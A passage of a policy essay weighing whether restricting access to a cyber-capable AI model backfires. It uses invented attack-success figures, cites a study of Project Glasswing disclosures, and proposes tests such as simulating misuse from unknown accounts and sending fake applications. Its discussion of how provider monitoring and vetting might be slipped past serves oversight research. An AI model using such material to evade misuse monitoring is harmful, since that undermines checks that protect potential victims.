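Gomes thinks a monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more users where auditors can see them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is closer to this than to a ban, because a blocked security researcher can apply for more access. The backfire argument is stronger against rules that exclude a whole country or leave independent biologists with no programme to join.

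RUSI expects restrictions to encourage other countries to rely on open-weight and national models, and mentions Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. These models show that countries want alternatives, but Latam-GPT was announced in February, before the June order, so its announcement wasn't a response to the order. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest reducing the pressure to seek alternatives by giving priority access to allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders, who need the same capabilities that governments want to restrict.

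Restriction backfires if the attackers it pushes elsewhere succeed more often than they would have on a monitored service. Suppose 100 attackers could use a hosted model that would let 20 per cent of them succeed, but the provider's monitoring stops 60 per cent of those attacks:

monitored general access: 100 × 20% × 40% = 8 successful attacks

Now suppose the provider admits only vetted users and keeps out all 100 attackers. Some give up, and the others use an open-weight model with a 10 per cent success rate and no monitoring:

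25 give up: 75 × 10% = 7.5 successful attacks

10 give up: 90 × 10% = 9 successful attacks

With these invented figures, vetting helps slightly if a quarter of the attackers give up and backfires if only a tenth do. As open-weight models improve, vetting has to deter more people to be worthwhile. But if the provider's monitoring rarely works, vetting looks much better. The example leaves out the burden on legitimate users and the benefit of giving defenders early access.

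### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Mosk provides the best evidence so far on that early access. After Project Glasswing began, its large American members more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese technology firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had worked only on the members' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Exclusion from Mythos may therefore have helped some non-members by shifting human researchers to software that the model wasn't examining.

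The share of the members' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but Mosk found no change in the number exploited. If a company's disclosures rise from 100 to 250 and attackers still exploit one flaw, the exploited share falls from 1 to 0.4 per cent even though attacks haven't fallen. The results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't cause a wave of attacks, but weaker evidence that Glasswing prevented attacks, because nobody knows which of the newly found flaws attackers would otherwise have discovered.

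Mosk also can't show what would have happened if everyone had received Mythos Preview. To judge the restriction itself, researchers would need to know how often monitoring stops attackers, how well substitutes work for them, and how many give up. Testers could estimate the first by simulating misuse from accounts that the provider's monitoring staff don't know about. They could estimate the second by setting the same tasks for people of similar skill, some using a hosted model and others an open-weight one.

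Finding out how many attackers give up is much harder. Investigators could record which models criminals used in real attacks and whether they had first tried a restricted one. A pattern of failed applications followed by successful attacks with open-weight models would support Gomes. If most of the people whose applications failed abandoned their plans or managed only minor attacks, the case for vetting would be stronger.

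Researchers could test providers' vetting by sending applications from invented customers, as researchers have done with firms that set up shell companies. The results would support Google DeepMind's proposal if providers usually refused the suspicious applicants and admitted the honest ones. Pooled records would support Ansari's emphasis on coordination if they exposed misuse that individual providers had missed.

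When it has a backlog, Anthropic could admit equally qualified applicants in random order and compare the flaws that the earlier and later groups found and fixed. This would show what legitimate users lose by waiting, without the bias that comes from choosing the most capable organisations first.
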